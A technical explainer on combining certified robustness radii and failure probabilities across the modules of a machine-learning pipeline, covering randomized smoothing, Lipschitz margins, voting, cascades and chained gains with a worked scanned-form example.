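# Combining certified radii and failure probabilities across the modules of a pipeline

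## What a certified radius and a failure probability promise

Certified robustness is the study of proofs that a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. The field arose because an attacker can change the class a neural network assigns to an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after someone adds faint noise. Researchers have proposed many defences against such inputs, and attackers have broken many of them. A certificate, by contrast, is a theorem that covers every alteration up to a given size, however it is made.

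Most of this work concerns a single model, but practical systems are often pipelines of several modules, each with its own input and output, whose outputs together determine one final answer. If every module has its own certificate, an engineer will want one guarantee for the whole pipeline. The arithmetic is mostly easy (the smallest radius and the sum of the failure probabilities), but the result is valid only if the certificates match. Two certificates may measure distance differently or protect different inputs, and their "failure probabilities" may be unrelated quantities.

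### Perturbations, norms and two kinds of radius

A perturbation is a change δ to an input x, so that the module receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of that change as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Suppose a scan has a million grey pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. Shifting every pixel by one step gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of 3.9. Turning one white pixel black gives 1 in both norms. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 norm of 1 is also enough to change 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8.

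The true radius of a module at x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its output (strictly an infimum, since there may be no smallest one). A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the true radius. Computing the true radius of a large network is rarely feasible. *MACER* (2020), a paper on training classifiers to have large certified radii, cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). A small certified radius may therefore mean that the module is fragile at that input or that the proof is weak.

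Definitions of the certified radius differ on whether the module's answer must be correct. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) sets the radius to zero wherever the answer is wrong. Other definitions require only that the answer not change. The second convention is more convenient for combining certificates, because the correct answer is not known when a module is in use, but it requires a separate number for correctness.

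Massena and colleagues distinguish three main ways to obtain a certified radius: formal verification, Lipschitz constants and randomized smoothing. Formal verification uses a solver to bound the network's outputs over every allowed perturbation. It scales badly with network size, so only the other two methods are practical for most large modules.

### A margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input does. A classifier typically computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin, M, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A perturbation can change the answer only by closing this gap, and L limits how much a perturbation of a given size can shrink it.

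*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives a certified ℓ2 radius of M/(√2·L), where M is the margin between the top score and the runner-up, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the score vector. If the top score falls by a and a rival rises by b, the score vector moves by at least √(a² + b²), which is never less than (a + b)/√2. Closing the gap requires a + b to reach M, so the scores must move by at least M/√2 and the input by at least M/(√2·L). With a margin of 1.2 and L = 1.5, the certified radius is 0.57. For a two-class module that decides by the sign of a single score f(x), the radius is |f(x)|/L.

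A good L is hard to find. The usual bound for a deep network multiplies the Lipschitz constants of its layers, and the product can be far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this reduces the certified radius, along with other sources of looseness, for a network with ordinary training. Their computed L was 39.9 times the network's global Lipschitz constant, which was 1.13 times the local constant near the data. The smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was 1.82 times the radius computed from the local constant. Multiplied together, these estimates make that perturbation about 80 times as large as the certified radius.

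One remedy is to build the network from layers that cannot stretch distances, so that L = 1 by construction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with models of up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark with a thousand classes, the best model for each radius was both correct and certified on 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and on 22.4% at radius 1. These certificates are deterministic because computing them involves no random sampling, so an unlucky sample cannot make one false.

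### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certified radius without analyzing the network's internals. It replaces a classifier f with a classifier g that runs f repeatedly on noisy copies of the input. Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and g returns the class that f outputs most often.

Cohen and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the idea of using this vote as a provable defence. The earlier proofs gave smaller radii than the vote justified, though, and the 2019 paper is the origin of the formula now in general use. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p under the noise, with p above one half. Then the answer of g is the same for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

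R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the bell curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and the radius is about 0.82.

The proof considers all classifiers that give the top class a vote of p at x and finds the one whose vote falls fastest as the input moves. That classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and its vote after a perturbation δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the worked case, a perturbation of size 0.5 leaves at least 74% of the vote, and one of size 0.82 leaves at least 50%, at which point the top class may lose its majority. The radius R is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed the transformed vote, Φ⁻¹ of the probability, to be a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the input. The transformed vote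 at x is Φ⁻¹(p) above its value at a vote of 50%, and dividing this margin by 1/σ gives R.

No larger radius can be derived from p and σ alone, but a particular module's true radius may be much larger than its certified radius. The two are equal when f is a two-class linear classifier. They differ for a one-dimensional classifier constructed by Cohen and colleagues, which returns one class on a short interval around zero and the other class everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval of ±0.613, the outer class wins the vote at every input, so the true radius is infinite. At zero it wins with only 54%, so the certified radius there is 0.1.

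Nobody can compute a neural network's vote exactly, so p has to come from samples. CERTIFY, a procedure from the same paper, first picks a candidate class using a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments). It then counts how often f returns that class on a second, independent batch of 100,000, and converts the count into a lower confidence bound p using the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard binomial formula. The second batch has to be independent because a count from the first would favour whichever class happened to appear too often in it. If p does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. To reach p = 0.95 with a 0.001 chance of error, the candidate needs about 95.2% of the 100,000 votes.

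The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the bound p is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

CERTIFY is still in use with little change. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, follow it for image classification and adapt it to labelling individual pixels and matching images with text. They keep α = 0.001 but draw only 100 certification samples, which lowers the cap to 1.5σ, too low to certify the radius of 0.82 in the worked case. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two-stage sampling to perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that let a system recognise altered copies of an image.

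The main complaint is the amount of computation required. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. Their faster method approximates the network by a linear function near the input and samples from a simpler distribution that stands in for the true vote. The confidence bound covers random error in that sampling but not any difference between the simpler distribution and the true vote, so an engineer who uses such a certificate should record the approximation as an assumption.

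### Two quantities called "failure probability"

In smoothing, α is the probability of a sampling error when the module and input are fixed and only the noise samples vary. The second batch may by chance contain too many votes for the candidate class, which puts p above the true vote share and may make the radius too large. Cohen and colleagues prove that CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α. An engineer chooses α, and a small value reduces the radius only slightly. In the worked case, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million shrinks the radius from 0.822 to about 0.817.

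The module error rate, ε, is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the module fails. When attacks matter, a correct answer without a large enough certificate also counts as a failure. Papers usually report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of inputs on which the output is both correct and certified to radius r or more. At that radius, ε is one minus the certified accuracy. The module and the inputs it receives determine ε, so it is not a chosen setting, and drawing more noise samples will not correct a wrong answer.

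Neither α nor ε can substitute for the other. Hu and colleagues' ImageNet model is deterministic, so its α is 0, but its ε is 58.8% at radius 36/255. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives a more extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, with a vote of 0.75. It receives a certificate at every input, but if ten classes were equally common, ε would be 90%, however small α was.

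The substitution also fails in the other direction. Suppose a module has ε = 1% at radius 0.25, and someone certifies its answers with α = 0.2. On an input where the smoothed module is not robust to 0.25, the procedure may still certify that radius up to one time in five. The low ε makes such inputs rare in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can search for them.

The two quantities do meet when someone measures certified accuracy with a sampled procedure, because some certificates in the count may be false. Cohen and colleagues give a correction. If a share A of m test inputs comes out correct and certified, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share among those inputs is at least

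(A − α − √(2α(1−α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

With A = 95% and α = ρ = 0.001, the lower bound is 94.0% for 500 inputs and 94.9% for 10,000. This correction accounts only for sampling error in the noise. The test inputs are also a sample, so extending the result to future inputs requires a further correction.

Other figures resemble α or ε but measure different things. *PROVEN* (2018) certifies the probability that a prediction survives random noise of bounded size, which is a weaker guarantee than surviving every perturbation of that size. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the smoothed vote in a single pass and corrects its predictions using calibration inputs. The failure probability of its certificate is taken over the choice of calibration inputs and of the new input as well as over the noise, so it is an average across inputs and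 cannot serve as an α for one particular form. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that robustness against actual attacks exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the attack figure leaves out inputs that the detector already got wrong, while certified accuracy counts them as failures.

### What a usable certificate must specify

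A bare statement such as "radius 0.5, 99.9% confidence" is not enough to combine with anything. A usable certificate has to specify five things.

- The input that the perturbation changes. Niazi and colleagues, in their image-to-text experiments, add noise to the vector that a model has computed from the image. Their certificate there covers changes to the vector, and a bound on changes to the pixels would need a further argument.
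- The norm. For an input with d coordinates, an ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d, by a conversion that Cullen and colleagues set out. On the million-pixel scan, an ℓ2 radius of 0.35 tolerates a shift of 0.00035 in every pixel, less than a tenth of one grey step. Some certified regions are not balls at all: that of Niazi and colleagues is an ellipsoid, longer in directions in which similar data vary more, and their single radius means nothing without its axes.
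- The property preserved. Often it is the top class, but *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies that the smoothed probability of "unsafe" stays above a very low threshold, and Massena and colleagues certify that the share of correctly labelled pixels stays above a chosen level. Abstention needs a mention as well. In service, a smoothed module estimates its vote from a modest number of samples and declines to answer when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force this with a perturbation slightly inside the certified radius.
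- The radius, and the input at its centre. A module in service certifies the input it received, which an attacker may already have altered. As Cullen and colleagues stress, altered inputs can earn certificates too. The certificate still helps if the alteration was smaller than the certified radius, because the original input then lies inside the ball and gets the same answer.
- The source of each probability: noise samples, a distribution of inputs, calibration data, or none of these for a deterministic certificate.

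### Three modules and one scanned form

A hypothetical office processes scanned forms with three modules. A classifier identifies the type of form, a code reader extracts the reference code, and a signature detector reports whether the form is signed. The pipeline files a signed form under its type and code and sends an unsigned one back, so the three outputs determine the final answer. All three modules read the same scan, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and each has a randomized-smoothing certificate in the ℓ2 norm. Each certificate preserves the module's whole output (the type, the complete code, or the yes-or-no on the signature). The figures are invented.

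| Module | Certified radius on one form | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | ε at radius 0.25 | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-type classifier | 0.80 | 95% | 5% | 0.001 |
| Code reader | 0.50 | 97% | 3% | 0.001 |
| Signature detector | 0.35 | 99% | 1% | 0.001 |

With σ = 0.5, these radii would correspond to lower bounds on the vote of about 94.5%, 84.1% and 75.8%. The signature detector has the smallest radius on this form but the best certified accuracy over forms in general. Both can be true because the radius applies to one scan, while certified accuracy is measured over the whole stream.

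Two rules combine the certificates. Under the minimum rule, if all the modules read the same input and their radii use the same norm, no perturbation smaller than the smallest certified radius can change the final answer. Under the sum rule, which follows from the union bound, the chance that at least one module fails is at most the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, provided these are all of the same kind.

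For this form, the minimum rule gives a radius of 0.35, and the sum rule applied to α gives a chance of at most 0.003 that any of the three certificates is false. The sum rule applied to ε gives 9%, so all three outputs are correct and certified to radius 0.25 on at least 91% of forms.

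## Combining radii when every module reads the same input

To prove the minimum rule, let modules M₁, …, Mₖ all read the same input x, with certified radii r₁, …, rₖ in the same norm, and let a final step h turn their outputs into the answer h(M₁(x), …, Mₖ(x)). If a perturbation δ is smaller than every radius, each module returns the same output on x + δ as on x, so h receives the same outputs and gives the same answer. This proves the combined radius of 0.35 for the scanned form.

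The proof holds however the radii were obtained, so a Lipschitz certificate can be combined with a smoothed one. It also holds when the modules' failures are dependent, because it covers every δ, including one chosen to attack all the modules at once.

The proof requires h to read only the certified outputs. Suppose the office sends a form to a clerk whenever the code reader's confidence score falls below 90%. The certificate guarantees that the code stays the same up to a radius of 0.50, but a tiny perturbation may move the score from 91% to 89%, which sends the form to the clerk. The office can fix this by treating "score at least 90%" as the output of a fourth module and certifying that too. The rule also fails for a module that reads another module's output, because that output may have changed by more than the scan did.

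### When the minimum is exact and when it is loose

The minimum radius is exact if the answer is the full list of outputs and each radius is the module's true radius. Some perturbation only slightly larger than the minimum changes the output of the module with the smallest radius, and therefore the list. For a signed form, the office's answer works like a full list because a different type, code or signature decision would send the form somewhere else.

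For an unsigned form, the pipeline's certified radius can be larger than the minimum rule gives. Suppose the detector finds no signature, with a radius of 0.60, while the classifier has a radius of 0.80 and the code reader 0.50. The minimum rule gives 0.50. But the office sends back every unsigned form, whatever its type and code, so the detector's result alone determines the output, and the pipeline's certified radius is 0.60.

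A more general rule covers such cases. Call a set of modules decisive at x if their current outputs fix the final answer, whatever the other modules return. Below the smallest radius in a decisive set, the answer cannot change. An engineer may pick whichever decisive set gives the best result:

R = the maximum, over all decisive sets S, of the smallest radius in S.

The set of all modules is always decisive, so R is never below the plain minimum.

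The other source of slack is loose module certificates, and one loose certificate is enough to make the pipeline's loose. If a pipeline needs the output of Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, its certified radius can't exceed that network's, which is about one-eightieth of the size of the smallest successful attack. Improving a module's certificate therefore helps only if that module has the smallest radius. Raising the detector's radius from 0.35 to 0.50 raises the pipeline's by the same amount, but raising it further has no effect until the code reader's radius increases too.

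### Voting

Suppose the office instead runs three signature detectors on each scan and takes the majority answer. All three report a signature, with radii of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.35. A perturbation below 0.50 can change only the third detector's answer, and the other two would outvote it, so the second-largest radius, 0.50, applies to the majority answer. In general, if n modules agree and any m of them are enough to decide the answer, the m-th largest radius applies. With five agreeing detectors and a majority of three, that is the third largest.

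The combined radius depends on which detectors agree. If the detector with radius 0.50 had reported no signature, the other two would form the majority, and both would have to keep their outputs to preserve it, so the radius would be 0.35.

Even with exact module radii, the voting rule can be loose, because one perturbation has to change the outputs of two detectors at once. For example, if the three detectors have flat, mutually perpendicular decision boundaries at distances 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80 from the scan, the shortest perturbation that crosses two of them has length √(0.35² + 0.50²), or about 0.61. The rule certifies only 0.50, which would be exact if all three boundaries lay in the same direction.

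*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for any number of models and any weights. At a chosen radius, the votes for the winning class from models certified to that radius must exceed the votes of all uncertified models plus the certified votes for any one rival. This condition assumes the worst case, in which every uncertified model switches to the strongest rival.

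In their thought experiment, three models are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, and exactly two of them succeed on each of the first 75. The vote is then correct and certified on those 75 inputs. This is the most possible, since the models have 150 successes between them and each certified vote needs two. The least is 25, when all three succeed together on 25 inputs and singly on the rest. Voting therefore helps only when the models' successes overlap on enough inputs, which Mangal and colleagues found difficult to arrange on realistic data.

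### Radii in different norms

Before taking a minimum, an engineer has to express the radii in one norm. For an input with d coordinates, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The first inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the largest square, and the second because none of the d squares exceeds the largest. The first inequality therefore converts an ℓ∞ radius r into an ℓ2 radius r, and the second converts an ℓ2 radius r into an ℓ∞ radius r/√d. Improving either factor requires knowing more about the module, because a change to a single coordinate makes the first inequality an equality, and an equal change to all coordinates does the same for the second.

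Both norms are commonly used on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Suppose one module has an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and another has an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Common norm | First module | Second module | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0090 | 0.031 | 0.0090 |

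The ℓ∞ result looks smaller, but it allows many changes that the ℓ2 result does not, such as shifting every colour value by two steps of 1/255. That change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.43. The ℓ2 result also allows changes that the ℓ∞ result excludes, such as shifting one value by seven steps.

Keeping both limits is better where possible. By the same proof as before, any δ with ‖δ‖₂ < 0.5 and ‖δ‖∞ < 8/255 leaves both modules' outputs unchanged. This region contains both converted balls and many other perturbations. For example, changing 200 colour values by seven steps each gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.39 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.027, which are within the original limits but beyond the converted ones. Conversion makes sense only when someone needs a single number, which should use the norm that best describes the expected attack.

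Units can cause the same kind of error as norms. Many image models rescale pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which doubles every distance. A radius of 0.5 measured after the rescaling is 0.25 on the original image.

### A selector in front of two networks

Certified networks are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs than the best uncertified ones. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) addresses this with ACE, a pipeline with one network of each kind and a selector that routes each input to one of them. On CIFAR-10, ACE reached 90.1% accuracy on unaltered images and was certified on 27.5% of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

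Both the selector and the network it chooses need a certificate. Suppose the certified network has a radius of 0.80 on some image, but the selector's radius is only 0.10. A perturbation of size 0.20 may make the selector choose the accurate network, which could return anything. The decisive set consists of the selector and the certified network, so the pipeline's radius is the smaller of their radii, 0.10. The accurate network needs no certificate for this image because its output is never used within that radius.

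Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the design with randomized smoothing in *Robust and Accurate* and named it ACES. Their preferred selector computes the entropy of the certified network's class probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, the selector votes for the certified network. The procedure for one image is as follows.

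1. Put the selector and the certified network through CERTIFY's two-stage sampling, which gives a lower bound on the vote for the leading choice of each. Each bound has a sampling error probability of α/2, so that the total is at most α.
2. If the selector chooses the certified network and both bounds exceed one half, return that network's class. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the smaller of the two bounds.
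3. If the selector clearly chooses the accurate network, return that network's class with a radius of 0.
4. If the selector's vote is too close to call, return a class only if the two networks agree on it, again with a radius of 0. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 is the minimum rule, which gives the pipeline the smaller of the two modules' radii. Both votes use the same σ, so the smaller vote gives the smaller radius. With σ = 0.5, a selector bound of 0.80 and a network bound of 0.95 correspond to radii of 0.42 and 0.82, so the pipeline's certified radius is 0.42.

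The entropy threshold sets the balance between accuracy and robustness, and an engineer can change it without retraining anything. Horváth and colleagues report the results below for 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using a certified network trained on images with Gaussian noise. A wrong answer counts as 0 in the average certified radius.

| σ | Entropy threshold | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
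|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 88.8% | 0.422 | 32.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 (certified network only) | 70.4% | 0.533 | 41.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.6 | 89.8% | 0.352 | 22.2% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 (certified network only) | 56.4% | 0.537 | 33.6% |

At σ = 1.00, the selector raises accuracy by 33 percentage points and reduces the average radius by about a third. At σ = 0.50, it raises accuracy by 18 points and reduces the average radius by about a fifth. The added accuracy has no guarantee because it comes from images that go to the accurate network.

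The σ = 0.50 system also shows how much requiring the second certificate reduces the share of certified images. At radius 0.5, the certified network was correct and certified on 41.4% of images, the selector's choice of that network was certified on 39.2%, and both held on 32.4%. If the two had been independent, both would have held on about 16%. They coincide so often because the selector reads the certified network's entropy, which tends to be low on images that this network can certify.

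### Cascades

A cascade tries its modules in a fixed order and returns the first acceptable answer. One published design accepts the first model that is certified at the chosen radius ε and treats that model's certificate as the cascade's. Mangal and colleagues prove that reusing the certificate this way is invalid, even when every model's certificate is true.

Their counterexample uses two models. At x, the first model has no certificate and the second returns class y with a certificate, so the cascade returns y as certified. At a point x′ within ε of x, the first model returns a different class y′ with a certificate, so the cascade returns y′. The second model still returns y at x′, as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade doesn't use that output. The final step depends on each model's certified-or-not flag as well as its class, and the certificates don't guarantee that the flag stays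 the same within ε.

The error was serious in practice. Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades that an earlier group had trained, including one for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. That cascade had given correct, certified answers on 96.3% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but it was correct on only 11.2% under attack. The best single model in it had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded on between 2.7% and 17.7% of the images that the cascades had classified correctly and certified.

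*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) gives a valid cascade of smoothed classifiers. Each stage uses a different noise level, and the cascade starts with the largest, which can give the largest radii but blurs the most detail. If a class has more than half of the vote at a stage, the cascade returns that class and stops. Otherwise the stage abstains and the input passes to the next lower noise level. If every stage abstains, the cascade abstains too.

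For the answer ŷ to survive a perturbation, the stage that returned it must keep giving it a majority. The stages that abstained need only a certificate that none of them gives a majority to a different class. They do not have to keep abstaining, because the answer stays the same if one of them starts to return ŷ.

Certifying a cascade requires an upper bound on the vote for every rival class at every stage that abstained. Suppose a rival's share of the vote is at most q < 1/2 at a stage with noise σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the rival's share gives a quantity that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of perturbation, so the rival cannot reach one half unless the perturbation has size at least σΦ⁻¹(1 − q). The cascade's radius is the smallest of these distances and the ordinary radius of the stage that answered.

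For example, a document-type classifier might have two stages. The first, at σ = 1.0, gives "invoice" 45% of the vote and "receipt" at most 30%, with the rest spread over other types, so it abstains. The second, at σ = 0.5, gives "invoice" at least 95%, for a radius of 0.82. But "receipt" could win the first stage after a perturbation of 0.52, so the cascade's radius is 0.52. If "receipt" had 45% in the first stage, the radius would drop to 0.13. An abstention therefore reduces the radius much more when a wrong class has almost won than when the votes are widely scattered.

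Jeong and Shin tested the method on ImageNet with noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. Compared with a single classifier at σ = 1.00, the cascade raised certified accuracy from 30.6% to 69.0% at radius 0 and from 25.8% to 42.4% at radius 0.5. At radius 2.0, accuracy rose only two points, to 14.6%. Most of the benefit came from images on which no class clearly won the vote at the noisiest stage. However, a stage that gives high confidence to a wrong class stops the cascade before a better stage can run. On CIFAR-10, cascading cut errors with a low vote from 43.8% of images to 5.0%, but errors with a majority vote rose from 7.6% to 14.5%.

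### Choosing the noise level first

A later design replaces the sequence of stages with a selector. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, train one network to predict which noise level will give each image the largest certified radius. They smooth this network so that its choice also has a certified radius, then run a smoothed classifier at the chosen level. The final radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the classifier's radius.

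Sun and colleagues prove the result from the Lipschitz property of the transformed vote and have checked their proofs in Lean, a computer proof assistant. If the noise levels come from a fixed list, the result also follows directly from the minimum rule. Each level defines a separate smoothed module that reads the same image, and the selector and the module it picks form a decisive set. The classifiers at the other levels need no certificate, whereas Jeong and Shin's cascade needs bounds for every stage that abstained.

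The selector's radius can still limit the pipeline's. A smoothed module's radius scales with its σ, so Sun and colleagues give the selector at least as much noise as the largest level it can choose. They also train it to make the same choice on different noisy copies of an image. It then picks the best level less often, but its own radius is less often the smaller of the two. On CIFAR-10, this slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones.

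Certified accuracy on ImageNet, with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, compares with Jeong and Shin's cascade as follows.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and Shin | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The selector does better at medium radii and the cascade does better at the largest. The cascade always tries the highest noise first, which favours large radii even on images where a lower level would have certified more. On CIFAR-10, the selector took 22.6 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. The cascade averaged 20.2 seconds but needed 42.2 when an image went through all three stages.

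The selector can also choose among entirely different models. Sun and colleagues tested this with two smoothed classifiers, one suited to small radii and one to large, and suggest extending it to models with deterministic certificates. Such a model may well have an ℓ∞ certificate while the smoothed selector has an ℓ2 one, but this mismatch need not reduce the guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 image, every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 2/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.435. A selector with an ℓ2 radius of 0.44 therefore fully preserves the selected model's ℓ∞ guarantee of 2/255.

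## Combining radii when one module feeds the next

In a chain, taking the minimum radius can give a false guarantee, because a later module's radius applies to changes in that module's own input, not the pipeline's. Suppose the office runs each scan through an enhancer and a cropper before reading the reference code. The enhancer checks that the page is upright and multiplies the contrast by 4. The cropper then finds the box containing the code and passes that part of the page to the code reader. The enhancer's check has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The cropper's choice of box has a radius of 0.8, and some change of exactly that size makes it choose another box. The minimum rule gives the pipeline a radius of 0.5, but a change of 0.2 to the original scan can grow to 0.8 in the enhancer and cause the cropper to send the wrong part of the page to the code reader.

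### Dividing each radius by the earlier gains

The corrected rule uses each module's gain, an upper bound on how much the module can enlarge a change passing from its input to its output. The enhancer has a gain of 4. The cropper also shrinks the image by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one, which gives it a gain of 0.5. (If all four pixels in a block change by c, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 2c before averaging and c afterwards. Any other pattern shrinks more.)

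For a chain of modules with radii r₁, r₂, … and gains g₁, g₂, …, the certified radius on the original input is

R = the smallest of r₁, r₂/g₁, r₃/(g₁g₂), and so on,

where the divisor is always the product of all the earlier gains. To prove this, take a perturbation δ smaller than R. It is smaller than r₁, so the first module keeps its decision and its output moves by at most g₁‖δ‖. That is less than r₂, because R is at most r₂/g₁, so the next module keeps its decision too. Repeating the step takes the argument to the end of the chain.

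If the code reader has a radius of 1.0, the calculation is as follows.

| Module | Radius on its own input | Product of earlier gains | Radius on the original scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cropper | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Code reader | 1.0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 |

The pipeline's certified radius is 0.2, and the counterexample shows that no larger radius is valid. Lowering an early gain helps every later module. For example, with an enhancer gain of 2, the three figures would be 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0.

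A gain needs to hold only within the module's own radius. The cropper's gain of 0.5 fails once the cropper chooses a different box, because the new box may contain entirely different pixels. Each later radius must also be centred on the value that the earlier modules produce for this input, so the cropper must be certified on the enhanced page rather than the unenhanced one.

If one module's gain and the next module's radius use different norms, the earlier conversions apply. A gain in ℓ2 works unchanged with a radius in ℓ∞, but a gain in ℓ∞ must be multiplied by √d to work with a radius in ℓ2, where d is the number of values passed on. The rule also assumes that an attacker can change only the original scan, not the data passing between modules.

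### Why products of gains are loose

Multiplying gains gives the exact combined gain only if the change that one module enlarges most is also the change that the next enlarges most. Suppose one module multiplies a first coordinate by 4 and a second by 0.5, and the next module does the reverse. Each has a gain of 4, so the product is 16. Together they multiply both coordinates by 2, so their combined gain is only 2. Using 16 to carry the following module's radius back to the input therefore gives a radius eight times smaller than it should be.

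The direction of the change also matters for decisions. Suppose a module multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, and a later module with a radius of 0.8 uses only the second coordinate. The true radius is 0.8, but the rule gives 0.2.

Loose estimates of the individual gains make this much worse. In a neural network, the gain of a layer's weights is their spectral norm, the most that the weight matrix can stretch any vector. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple formulas overestimated this norm by 4 to 16 times per hidden layer in networks with up to twelve hidden layers. Multiplying these estimates made the product between ten thousand and ten billion times too large, so no input would have received a certificate. An iterative method estimates each norm accurately, but it cannot remove the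 looseness that comes from multiplying the norms.

An engineer can reduce that looseness by bounding the gain of two adjacent modules together, which would give 2 instead of 16 in the example above. It can also help to use a gain that holds only near the given input, which may be much smaller than one that holds everywhere. Networks built to have a gain of 1, such as those of Hu and colleagues, don't increase the product, however many of them the chain contains.

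### When an early label stays fixed

Suppose the document-type classifier, with its radius of 0.80, passes only its label to a module that looks up the responsible department. No perturbation below 0.80 changes the label, so the lookup module receives the same input, returns the same department, and needs no certificate. In the gain rule, the classifier has a gain of 0 within its radius. Every later term would then require division by zero and is counted as infinite, so the later radii do not affect the combined radius.

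In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proves a general version for two deterministic modules, where the second reads only the output of the first. If the first module's output is constant throughout a ball of perturbations around an input, the final output is constant there too. The share of inputs with a stable answer is therefore at least as high for the chain as for its first module. It may be higher, because the second module can map different labels to the same answer. For example, if invoices and receipts both go to the accounts department, confusing them doesn't change where the document is sent.

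The lemma has limits, most of which Maloyan states:

- Random decoding breaks it. A language model that samples its words can give two different answers to the same label. A fixed label then preserves the probability of each answer, but not the answer itself.
- Feedback loops break it. If the second module's output returns to the first, the first module has a new input in the next round, which the original certificate does not cover.
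- The order matters. A robust second module cannot protect a fragile first one, as the enhancer and cropper showed.
- The lemma gives no information about a module such as the enhancer, whose output changes whenever the scan does. A chain that starts with one needs the gain rule.

### A partly machine-checked budget for language-model pipelines

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies the gain rule to systems built around large language models. The proposal leaves the model itself unverified and attaches certificates to the structured computations around it, in a form that Lean can check. Each layer i has a gain gᵢ and a margin mᵢ, which plays the part of a radius, and the "budget" of the pipeline is

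B = the minimum over i of mᵢ / (g₁ · … · gᵢ₋₁).

Lean has checked the proof for two layers. The theorem for any number of layers and the budget formula are only "specified", meaning that the paper states both precisely and proves the theorem by hand, but has no finished Lean proof of either. This gap is small because the missing step is the short induction given above.

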